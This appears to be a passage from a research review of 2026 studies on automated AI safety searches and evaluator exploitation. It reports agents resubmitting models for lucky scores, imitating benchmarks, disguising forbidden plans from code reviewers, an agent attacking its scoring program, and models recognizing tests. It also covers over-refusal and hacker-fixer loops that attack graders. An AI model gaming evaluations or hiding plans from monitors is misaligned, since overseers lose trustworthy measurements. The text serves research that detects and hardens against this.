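Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so each method also had to pass a capability gate. The gate used 300 questions from MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

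With so few questions, the intervals are wide, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the gate could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten of the reported methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the method against reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. None of these drops was large enough to fail the gate. But if training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten IFEval scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The loss is probably real, although that figure assumes independent runs and some of these shared a target model.

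Anthropic's summary of the study nevertheless says the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The later version of the paper says, more carefully, that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities.

A gate with this much tolerance lets the search trade some instruction-following for a higher safety score, because a method gains nothing by staying well clear of the limit. The agents did include a component meant to preserve general ability in 63% of their methods. A better statistical test would also have helped, because two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. Testing the difference directly would have caught drops about 30% smaller with the same questions. Such improvements would not protect abilities that the three tests don't measure.

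The single-benchmark jailbreak runs had another gate, against *over-refusal*, which means turning down requests that the model should answer. The gate was needed because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests, and a search will find such models unless another check rules them out. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this gate had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%.

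### Reviewing the code

Before training began, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the method's code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data in any form, or training data written by the agent or a larger model. A second reviewer compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. Approval covered only the exact code reviewed.

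After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 checked what it had flagged. Chen and colleagues counted 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and that was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

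The 2.4% covers only the attempts that the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Using the same model as agent and reviewer adds a risk, since both may share the same idea of what counts as legitimate. The rules also leave a gap for an agent that makes a trivial change to a good method before each submission. It benefits from luck just as much as an agent that resubmits the method unchanged, and is much harder to accuse of cheating.

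The rule against imitating benchmarks matters because training close to a test can raise the score on that test and little else. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), training older Claude models on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a rather different task. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

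A gain from training data that looks nothing like the test is therefore better evidence than an equal gain from data that resembles it. The reviewer could enforce this distinction only roughly. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing and what each one measured, and 94% of their methods used data built from templates or rules. One agent copied the structure of a sycophancy benchmark and planned to defend the copy as "a generic pressure pattern". There is no sharp line between a general exercise in resisting pressure and a copy of the test, and an agent that stays just within the rules may still produce a rather narrow method.

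### The hidden benchmark and the audit

The hidden benchmark for each failure had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, but in a different setting. For hallucination, it was a new dataset of summaries to check against their sources. Other hidden benchmarks were more similar to the visible ones. The power-seeking test used unseen games from a collection that also supplied two of the visible benchmarks, and the privacy test used a separate part of a visible benchmark. File permissions prevented the agents from accessing the hidden data.

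For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had used the hidden results to choose those ten methods, so this is a fair test. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the top three methods to test further. Taking the best of three equally good methods inflates its score by only about 0.85 standard deviations of noise, much less than taking the best of 150. But after this choice, the hidden score was no longer an independent measure of the chosen methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat only a later audit as an untouched test.

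The chosen methods' gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, tested on the same hidden benchmarks. The methods also went through the audit, which used Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as auditor, invented scenarios that might provoke each failure and talked to the model under test for one, three or five turns. Acting as judge, it then rated the worst behavior anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods were rated safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

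The audit provides the strongest evidence in the main study, because none of its scenarios came from a benchmark and the researchers selected nothing based on the results. It still shares some assumptions with the other tests. Its instructions called for new scenarios that would elicit the same behavior as the failure's benchmarks, so it could provide little evidence about other forms of the failure.

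Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the rankings for two failures, with 100 conversations per method. Lower ratings are safer:

| Rank by search score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom of the ranking and the middle. For prompt injection, a median method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than the median method, and the lowest-ranked method did significantly worse than no training at all, even though its search score was just above zero.

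Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening gains. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything relevant to the audit once a method does fairly well on them. The small models may have little room to improve further with 30 minutes of training. Or safety may improve steadily with the logarithm of the search score, in which case the gains would only appear to flatten. Two failures with four methods each are too little data to tell which explanation is right. The limit of the rating scale could explain some of the flattening for prompt injection, where the winner scored 2.1 and the best possible score is 1, but not for deception, where the winner scored 5.7.

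The audits show no sign of the sharp decline that appeared when researchers optimized language models hard against small reward models. But this search was much shorter, and the margins of error for deception were about 0.6 points either way, so the audits could have missed a modest decline.

Another experiment gives more reason to think that small differences in search score among the best methods are a poor guide to how those methods will behave in conversation. Chen and colleagues ran new searches in which a judge admitted only sufficiently novel methods. Against sycophancy, the new winner had a higher search score than the original but did worse in the audit, where it barely beat the untrained model. Against power seeking, the two winners had similar search scores, but the new one was much safer in the audit.

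### When the audit became the search score

Training against one failure can make another worse, and a search that scores only the first will not detect this. Chen and colleagues therefore ran further searches that scored ten kinds of failure together, a slightly different set from the ten in the main study. Scoring all ten with benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations per candidate. A single Petri audit could rate all ten from the same 548 conversations, so they used the audit as the search score.

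They also changed the formula. Many of the ten ratings were already close to the safe end, where a method could easily fail to improve one of them, and an ordinary geometric mean would then give zero. If *I* is the set of failures that a method improves and |*I*| is their number, the new score is

(|I| / 10) × (∏ cᵢ)^(1/|I|),

where the product runs only over the failures in *I*. A method that closes 30% of the gap on nine failures and slightly worsens the tenth scores 0.9 × 30%, or 27%.

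This formula can score a slight decline on one failure higher than a small improvement. If the method instead improves the tenth failure by a tenth of a percent, that failure enters the product and the score falls to about 17%. In this example, any improvement of less than about 10% on the tenth failure scores worse than a slight decline. A separate gate rejected significant declines, but small ones could pass. The search apparently did not exploit this weakness much in the run on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, since nine of its ten best accepted candidates improved on all ten failures.

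New gates covered other ways a model could look safe without being safe. One rejected models that produced gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless. Another rejected models that more often showed signs of recognizing the test, and a third rejected models that refused too much.

Over seven days, twelve agents submitted 340 models that the evaluator could score. The best accepted model scored 21.61. The highest-scoring model reached 48.02 but failed the over-refusal gate. It beat the best accepted model on nine of the ten failures, often by a wide margin, but the judge's average over-refusal rating had risen from 1.011 to 1.871. On the judge's scale, 5 meant an over-cautious refusal of a borderline request and 10 meant a refusal of something plainly harmless. An average of 1.871 could come from about one over-cautious refusal in five conversations, or from one plainly unjustified refusal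 in ten. Without the gate, this model would have won even though it was much less willing to help. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed this gate, and 63 failed only this one.

The gate probably understates the problem of needless refusals in everyday use, because the judge looked for them in the same adversarial conversations that tested safety. A separate set of ordinary requests would have measured them more directly.

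The accepted winner passed with no margin, since the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.024, was exactly at the limit. On a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001, and all 12 rejected models that outscored it had refused too much. When higher scores come from refusing more, the best accepted candidate will tend to lie right next to the limit, and may have passed only because of a lucky measurement. In these two cases, this probably did little harm, since the winners' average ratings were only 1.047 and 1.015.

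Chen and colleagues used the same approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. They let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for it, but not new training methods. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in the audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models, with roughly 15,000 times more efficient training.

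The audit was the only test not used to make choices in the main study, but here it guided every choice and also supplied the final result. The gates had helped select the winner too, so no independent test remained to confirm the 65%. Repeating the audit would correct for a lucky score, but it would not reveal whether the dataset happened to suit one auditor's scenarios or one judge's preferences. The comparison with the released model is also uneven if, as seems likely, that model was not chosen as the best of 50 on this audit.

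The old hidden benchmarks might not have helped much, because many public benchmarks become too easy for strong models. But the researchers could have held back a second audit, with scenarios from a different auditor and ratings from a different judge, and run it once on the winner. As it stands, the experiment shows that a weaker model can quickly improve a stronger one's score on a broad behavioral test. It is much weaker evidence that 2,400 examples could replace most of the usual alignment training, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

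### Do the results add up?

In the main study, a winning method had passed tests of several kinds. Bowkis and colleagues object mainly to treating each pass as a separate reason for confidence. They are concerned with what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Such an assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the uncertainties are related.

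Even a small chance that tests share an error can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and it takes five tests that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, passing all five reduces the chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.06%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that would let any unsafe model pass them all, and that they are otherwise independent. After the model passes all five, the chance that it is unsafe is about 2.5%, roughly forty times higher.

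Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error: AI agents have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have similar biases, and studies reuse one another's methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may not show up in any pairwise comparison of studies, and can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it could not becomes unreliable at once.

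Splitting the assessment into smaller questions does not remove the problem. *Debate* is one proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on hard questions. Two AI systems argue, and a person judges a single disputed step. That works if the steps form a deductive argument. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates, and someone still has to work out how they depend on one another. An agent could select a few key studies to keep this manageable, but people would then have to trust its selection.

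Chen and colleagues reply directly to part of this in their study of ten failures. In the first version, they argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they instead contrast "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with "open-ended human judgment".

The reply partly answers the worry that optimizing for human approval favors errors that reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing by writing a persuasive paper about a bad method, except perhaps a better chance of passing the code review. The rules were also fixed before the search, so other people can inspect the benchmarks, rerun the methods and repair a faulty test. The models were small, so a mistake would do little harm before somebody found it.

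But the benchmarks mostly move human judgement to an earlier stage. People decided which behaviors counted as deception, judged which benchmarks were valid after looking at a few dozen examples, and chose how large a loss of ability the gate could miss. Some of the scorers were language models. The change from "objective" to "pre-specified" therefore seems right, since a score can be fixed in advance and still be wrong. People also have to decide what a good score implies about a model in real use. Bowkis and colleagues expect this arrangement in the early stages of automation, with agents optimizing the metrics and people judging whether the improvement is real.

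The reply also does not address related errors. The study's experiments are more useful on this point than its argument, because they show that the defences did not all fail together. The extra prompt-injection benchmarks caught a method that would have passed the hidden one, and the over-refusal gate rejected models with high safety ratings. This combination of defences is clearly better than ten papers that rest on a single assumption.

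Those experiments reveal only errors that at least one of the tests detected. The hidden benchmarks and the main study's audits were designed to test for the same mechanism as the search benchmarks, so a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure could pass them all and still leave the model willing to lie when instructed to. In all the experiments, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, and ran and judged the audits. Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model meant for real use might well undergo. The results support only the conclusion that the methods reduce the failures these tests measure and that the reduction carries over to similar situations. Chen and colleagues mostly claim no more than that. These limitations would matter much more if someone used many such results to declare a powerful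 model safe.

### When a model recognizes the test

Every safety measurement in the study scored a model's behavior in a test situation. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, so it could pass the visible benchmarks, the hidden one and the audit. Different questions or better judges would not necessarily remove this shared blind spot.

The small models in the main study probably posed little risk of this kind. On a scale where 1 means no sign of recognizing the test, the two larger open models averaged 1.000 and 1.002 before training. Strong models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of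 cases.

A model might notice that a scenario looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. The test results alone cannot show whether the suspicion changed its behavior, because a model that behaves well everywhere would get the same scores as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

Chen and colleagues anticipated the problem and used the gate on signs of test recognition in their joint searches. The gate checks whether a candidate shows more of these signs than the model did before training. This was a strict requirement for the two open models, which almost never showed such signs. A model that already showed them on most tests would pass as long as training did not make them more frequent. The gate also depends on what the model writes in the conversation, so it would miss a model that recognized the test without mentioning it. A search could even favor such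 models, since they would keep the high safety score and avoid the penalty.

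## Evolved programs that exploited their evaluators

When a search produces ordinary programs instead of trained models, people can read the winning program to see how it got its score. Three research teams did so in 2026. Some of the high-scoring programs they found met every condition the evaluator checked, but the evaluator had omitted an important one. Others had adapted to the particular tasks used for scoring.

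### A compression policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. For long prompts, this *key–value cache* can take up more memory than the model itself. One remedy is to discard most entries after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to answer, but it is hard to choose entries that the model won't need for its answer.

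In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules to make this choice. Each candidate was a short program with one function that scored the tokens and another that selected which to keep. The search ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. The search score came from part of RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that mostly require a model to find or track information in a long text.

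In one experiment, two of four runs produced programs that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the same model with its whole cache. The researchers found this suspicious, and when they checked which tokens the programs had kept, they saw that none had been discarded.

The cause was a few missing characters in the selection function, which was supposed to rearrange the tokens so that the best *k* came last and then return only those *k*. The LLM had deleted the second step, so the function returned every token. The surrounding code did not enforce the limit, and the evaluator measured only how well the model answered. The search therefore rewarded the deletion like any other improvement, though it may well have been a slip.

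Poudel and colleagues added an assertion that the number of tokens kept must equal the budget, and the evaluator now treats a violation as invalid output rather than giving it a low score. They also restored the missing step in the two winning programs and retested them. One scored 68.2, about as good as several human-designed methods, and the other scored 27.0, worse than all five methods in the comparison. In the original search, every token had stayed in the cache, so a program's score did not depend on how good its rule for scoring tokens was.

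The same exploit displaced real progress in a longer run. By step 1,073, that run had found a program that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache, close to the researchers' best policy. At step 1,264, a program that discarded nothing scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not keep the earlier one. Markers in the file put the selection function off limits, but OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention them and its software didn't enforce them.

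The repaired evaluator may still have a gap. Some policies keep whole chunks of tokens, so their token count can't match the budget exactly. For these policies, Poudel and colleagues require only that the tokens be valid and distinct, that there be at least one, and that the count be the same for all prompts processed together. A program that returned every token could meet these conditions, and the search had rewritten the selection code, which determines how many tokens to keep. An upper limit on the count would be safer.

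### A perfect score for insecure code

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses, like those in Evo-Bench, for writing secure software. Most of the experiments used SecRepoBench, where a model fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. A task counts as solved only if the code passes both unit tests, which check that it works, and an attack program, which checks that a known vulnerability is gone. The search used 30 tasks. Of the 60 held-out tasks, 30 involved the same types of crash as the search tasks and 30 involved new types.

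In one variant, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose rate of working code did not fall. The winning harness got a perfect score, with code that worked on all 30 search tasks and every attack failing, whereas the starting harness had solved 46.7% of the tasks. But when the researchers read the records of what the winning harness had done, they found that its code was not secure.

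The paper doesn't describe the flaws or give a held-out score for this harness, so it is unclear how insecure code withstood every attack. The code may have stopped the known attack on each task but remained open to others, since withstanding a single attack is only a proxy for security.

The harness had not tampered with the grader. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every round of edits. When the researchers removed these protections in another run, the agent immediately targeted the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Each harness also contains self-tests, and the easiest way to get rid of a failure is to delete the test, so a separate check confirms that a new version still has all of its parent's tests.

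The main method in Yu and colleagues' paper keeps functionality and security as separate scores. It ranks a harness by its largest weighted shortfall,

max λⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ),

where *fⱼ* is the harness's score on objective *j*, *zⱼ* is the best score any harness has reached on it, and *λⱼ* is a weight. Lower is better. Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for functionality and 90 for security. A harness with 80 and 70 has a higher average than one with 72 and 76. With equal weights of one half, however, its largest shortfall is 10, compared with 7 for the other, so the more balanced harness wins.

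The search keeps several harnesses, each the best found for a different pair of weights. At the end, it picks the harness whose lower score on the search tasks is highest. The held-out tasks are used only to evaluate that harness.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Meta-Harness, an earlier system, rewrites the whole harness at once and here used feedback on both objectives. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also an earlier system, here merged the two objectives into a single reward.

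| System | Search tasks | Held-out, same crash types | Held-out, new crash types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting harness | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the security score by 20 points on the search tasks but left it unchanged on both held-out sets, because its harnesses were too specific to particular kinds of bugs. One assumed that every bug was an out-of-bounds read in text-decoding code, and another worked through a fixed list of repairs for out-of-bounds writes. Harmony Harness raised security by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20 on the new crash types, so a little over half of its gain carried over. Half of the gain also carried over to a second benchmark, BaxBench.

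It is unclear how much of this came from keeping the objectives separate. With a weighted average instead and the rest of the method unchanged, the share of search tasks solved fell from 76.7% to 70%, a difference of two tasks, and security fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. The paper reports no held-out results for that version.

Other parts of the method made a large difference on held-out tasks. The starting harness solved 43.3% of them. With the same objective and budget, rewriting the whole harness at once lowered this to 35.0%, while changing tools, skills and control logic separately raised it to 58.3%. Adding a planner that chose the steps for each task raised it further, to 76.7%.

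Yu and colleagues also credit an operation that looks for hard-coded assumptions and, where possible, replaces them with checks that the harness runs as it works. They tested it on only six tasks, and the gain was one more task solved.

### Probes tuned against a noisy score

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Google DeepMind wanted probes that detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, because running a probe costs far less than having another language model read every request. A prompt can be up to about a million tokens long, and the harmful request may be a tiny part of it.

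In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a standard design called an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, which generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. The search minimized the largest of several error rates, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted 50 times as heavily as missed attacks.

The researchers report that the run closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, which used different weights and additional training data, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a reduction of 28%. Two probes the researchers designed themselves had errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, and the three results did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

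The average combines an improvement on long prompts with a decline on known jailbreaks. The original probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, while the evolved probe missed 5%. But the miss rate on known jailbreaks rose from 2.4% to 11.3%. The search score had included long prompts but not jailbreaks.

The test on long prompts was also not fully independent of the search, because the search score used some of the long-prompt data that was held out for testing in the final comparison. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated the results much, since the evolved design also did well on public datasets with a different model. But on those datasets it did no better than the attention probe it evolved from, and they don't test whether a probe trained on short prompts works on very long ones.

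Noise caused some of the gap between the optimized error and the final results. The researchers think that much of the large early drop in the search's error came from candidates with lucky random seeds, another case of the winner's curse. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each candidate several times. They also tried simulating a simplified search to see whether more repetition would be worth the computing time.

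In a separate search, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt that tells an attacker model how to write jailbreaks. The metric counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the search sometimes produced jailbreaks long enough to crash the servers. The researchers then changed the metric to count missing responses as failures. The final prompt raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. An attack counted as a success only if the monitor missed it and an LLM judge found Gemini's answer at least as harmful as one from a version without safety training.

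Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, comparing the optimized score with metrics the search doesn't use, and working out why those metrics lag behind. They fix the set-up before starting a larger run. A small run takes little compute and reveals the flaws that even light optimization exploits. A larger run can reveal others, so researchers have to repeat the inspection each time they expand the search.

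### Reading each program before it becomes a parent

Inspecting programs only after a run ends can't stop the search from wasting computing time on an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system that inspects candidates during the search. After a program is scored, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the agent finds an exploit, the search can't use that program as a parent.

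An undetected exploit can spread quickly. Vesper divides its programs into five groups of at most five. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of a group, which in a full group is a single program. A program that used an exploit to get an impossibly high score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of its group's new programs, and many of them would probably inherit the exploit. The groups form a ring. After every 50 candidates, each group copies its top programs to its neighbours, so the exploit could reach all five groups within about 100 candidates.

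Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs that GPT-5.2-codex wrote, and 16.6% when the writing agents could also look up earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs that the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini wrote.

The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The second agent's judgments alone are weak evidence for this, because nobody measured their accuracy. The agent also ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so it may have missed the kinds of exploits that model would write itself. The raw scores are better evidence. In runs without the second agent, the stronger model's programs reported totals above ten billion, while the weaker model's best scores stayed within the possible range.

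A simple calculation shows what is possible. The circles' areas can add up to at most 1, so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

For the runs without the second agent, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 before reporting the best result, which could not have removed a valid packing. That one-line filter did at least as well as the agent:

| Model | Earlier attempts available | Best score with second agent | Best score with filter only |
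|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The paper says that detection helped the stronger model, but these scores don't support that. Each score is the best of only two runs, so small differences mean little. The second agent also used part of a fixed token budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates.

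The filter ran only when results were reported, so exploits could spread during those runs. More surprisingly, the searches still found excellent packings. One possible reason is that the stronger model needed only about a tenth of its budget to match AlphaEvolve's result, perhaps before any exploit took over.

Circle packing is an easy case for a filter. A program that overlapped its circles slightly could still score below 3, but a few more lines of code could check every pair for overlap. A second agent should be more useful on problems where nobody can write such a check.

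### Hidden tests, judges and file monitors

*EvilGenie* (2025) evaluates three ways of catching coding agents that cheat: held-out unit tests, an LLM judge and a check for edited test files. The agents solve programming problems in an environment where cheating is easy, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. The benchmark compares each method's verdicts with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

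Part of the reason may be that a failed held-out test is ambiguous. A program with the visible answers written into it will usually fail, but so will a genuine attempt with a bug. A check for edited files gives much clearer evidence when it finds one, but it can't detect answers written into the program itself.

In a search, however, neither the cheating program nor the buggy one should win, so held-out tests may be more useful there than *EvilGenie*'s result suggests. The harness that treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read contained no obvious trick, so a judge might have taken it for a sincere attempt at the problem.

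Yu and colleagues designed an LLM judge that estimates the risk that changes to a harness fit only the search tasks. The judge reads the changes between the harness and its parent, and a diagnosis of what they are meant to fix. Yu and colleagues withhold the detailed records of failed tasks from the judge, because almost any edit looks principled next to a real failure that it fixes.

To calibrate the judge, they planned to plant known faults in real harnesses, ranging from task names written into the code to rules of thumb that work only for the mix of crashes in the search tasks. They also planned to include harmless changes that look suspicious, such as a general-purpose tool named after the benchmark. Without those, a judge could do well by rejecting anything that mentions the benchmark. The paper reports no detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the judge catches the subtler faults.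 They use the judge only as a lightweight screen before held-out testing.

### Missing requirements and overfitting

The cache exploit would have passed any held-out test made of new questions, because a model that keeps its whole cache answers new questions as well as old ones. The two programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, although the search had used only part of it. One assertion repaired the evaluator because the missing requirement, a limit on the number of tokens, fits in a line of code. The same was true of the metric that rewarded crashed servers. Such repairs hold as long as the search can't edit the check.

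Overfitting needs a remedy other than assertions, because no single assertion can require a harness to fix bugs that nobody has listed. An assertion could forbid one hard-coded assumption, but the search could replace that assumption with another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's harnesses met the stated requirements on many search tasks, and only testing on new tasks showed that their security gains did not carry over.

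New data also has to differ from the search data in the right way. Poudel and colleagues' best policy, FRC, does discard most of the cache, and it scored 84.6 on RULER with 88% removed. Expected Attention, an older method, scored 42.2. The ranking reversed in a small exploratory test with multiple-choice questions about whole books. The model answered 40% of the questions correctly with its full cache, 36% with Expected Attention and 10% with FRC, again with 88% removed.

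RULER mostly rewards finding particular pieces of information, so more RULER questions would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers then ran another 500 steps from FRC, using LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, as the search score, but FRC was still the best program at the end. They suspect that the information available to the candidates, chosen with RULER in mind, did not include what long documents require.

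## Repairing evaluators by attacking them

When a search exploits a flaw in its evaluator, people usually repair the flaw and start again, as Poudel and colleagues did after their search found programs that kept the whole cache. Researchers can also look for flaws deliberately. They optimize against the evaluator, identify the bad candidates among those that score well, change the evaluator to reject them, and then attack the changed version.

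This loop requires a trusted outside verdict on whether each high-scoring candidate is an exploit or good work. The evaluator under repair can't supply that verdict, because it gave both the same high score. If a reviewer mistakes an exploit for good work, the flaw stays, and if they make the opposite mistake, the repaired evaluator will reject valid candidates.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, ran the loop by hand on the graders of their programming benchmark. One of their attacks on a speed test stored earlier outputs and returned them when an input was repeated. The grader scored this as a 194-fold speed-up, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The repaired grader changes the inputs on every timed call. Trusted verdicts were easy to get because the attacks had been designed to cheat and the reference solutions were known to be valid. The researchers tested each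 new check on both.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this work. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, showing them only the task descriptions. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. An LLM judge decided which successes were cheating. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a flagged cheat and found no false alarms, but they don't report how many cheats the judge missed.

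Their loop gives language models three roles. A *hacker* gets up to three tries to pass the task's grader without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* edits a copy of the grader to block the exploit. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

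The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with stronger models. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, the original grader accepted 62% of 133 attacks based on published exploits, and the repaired grader accepted none from round eight on. The success rate of attacks devised without hints fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

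These zeros are weaker evidence for the repairs than they look. The researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the grader, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. They also counted an attack as successful only if the grader credited it with at least a 12-fold speed-up.

The loop's final grader also rejected every valid program in the test. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver on KernelBench, and it never used the standard method of loading custom code. The fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, and nothing in the loop detected the mistake. One fixer corrected it in round 11, but the shared repairs from other tasks soon overwrote the correction. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer some valid programs that the grader had rejected and asked it to relax the repairs.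 The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini's valid programs and still stopped all the attacks.

The same relaxation affected the round-five grader very differently. Before the change, the grader accepted 5% of the known exploits and none of the valid programs. Afterwards, it accepted 98% of the valid programs, but also 41% of the known exploits and 61% of Gemini's own attacks. A low acceptance rate for exploits therefore means little without the acceptance rate for valid programs.

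Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, was harder to repair. On 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks. The solver was a language model this time, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. A single pass by the solver shows only that some valid solution still works, so a repair can still reject others. On one task, a fixer added a check that blocked a fake result but also rejected a legitimate variant of the method.

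### Fifteen rounds against stronger attackers

Several of the same researchers later improved the loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Before the first round, the system moves the grader into a separate sandbox that only listed output files can enter. Each repair must then pass an automatic review of whether the grader still tests the task, a replay of known valid solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that has not seen the grader.

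GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, attacked and repaired the graders for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the stronger Claude Opus 5 then succeeded. Informed attackers could read the current grader.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Unhinted attacks | Known exploits | Informed attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
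| In separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

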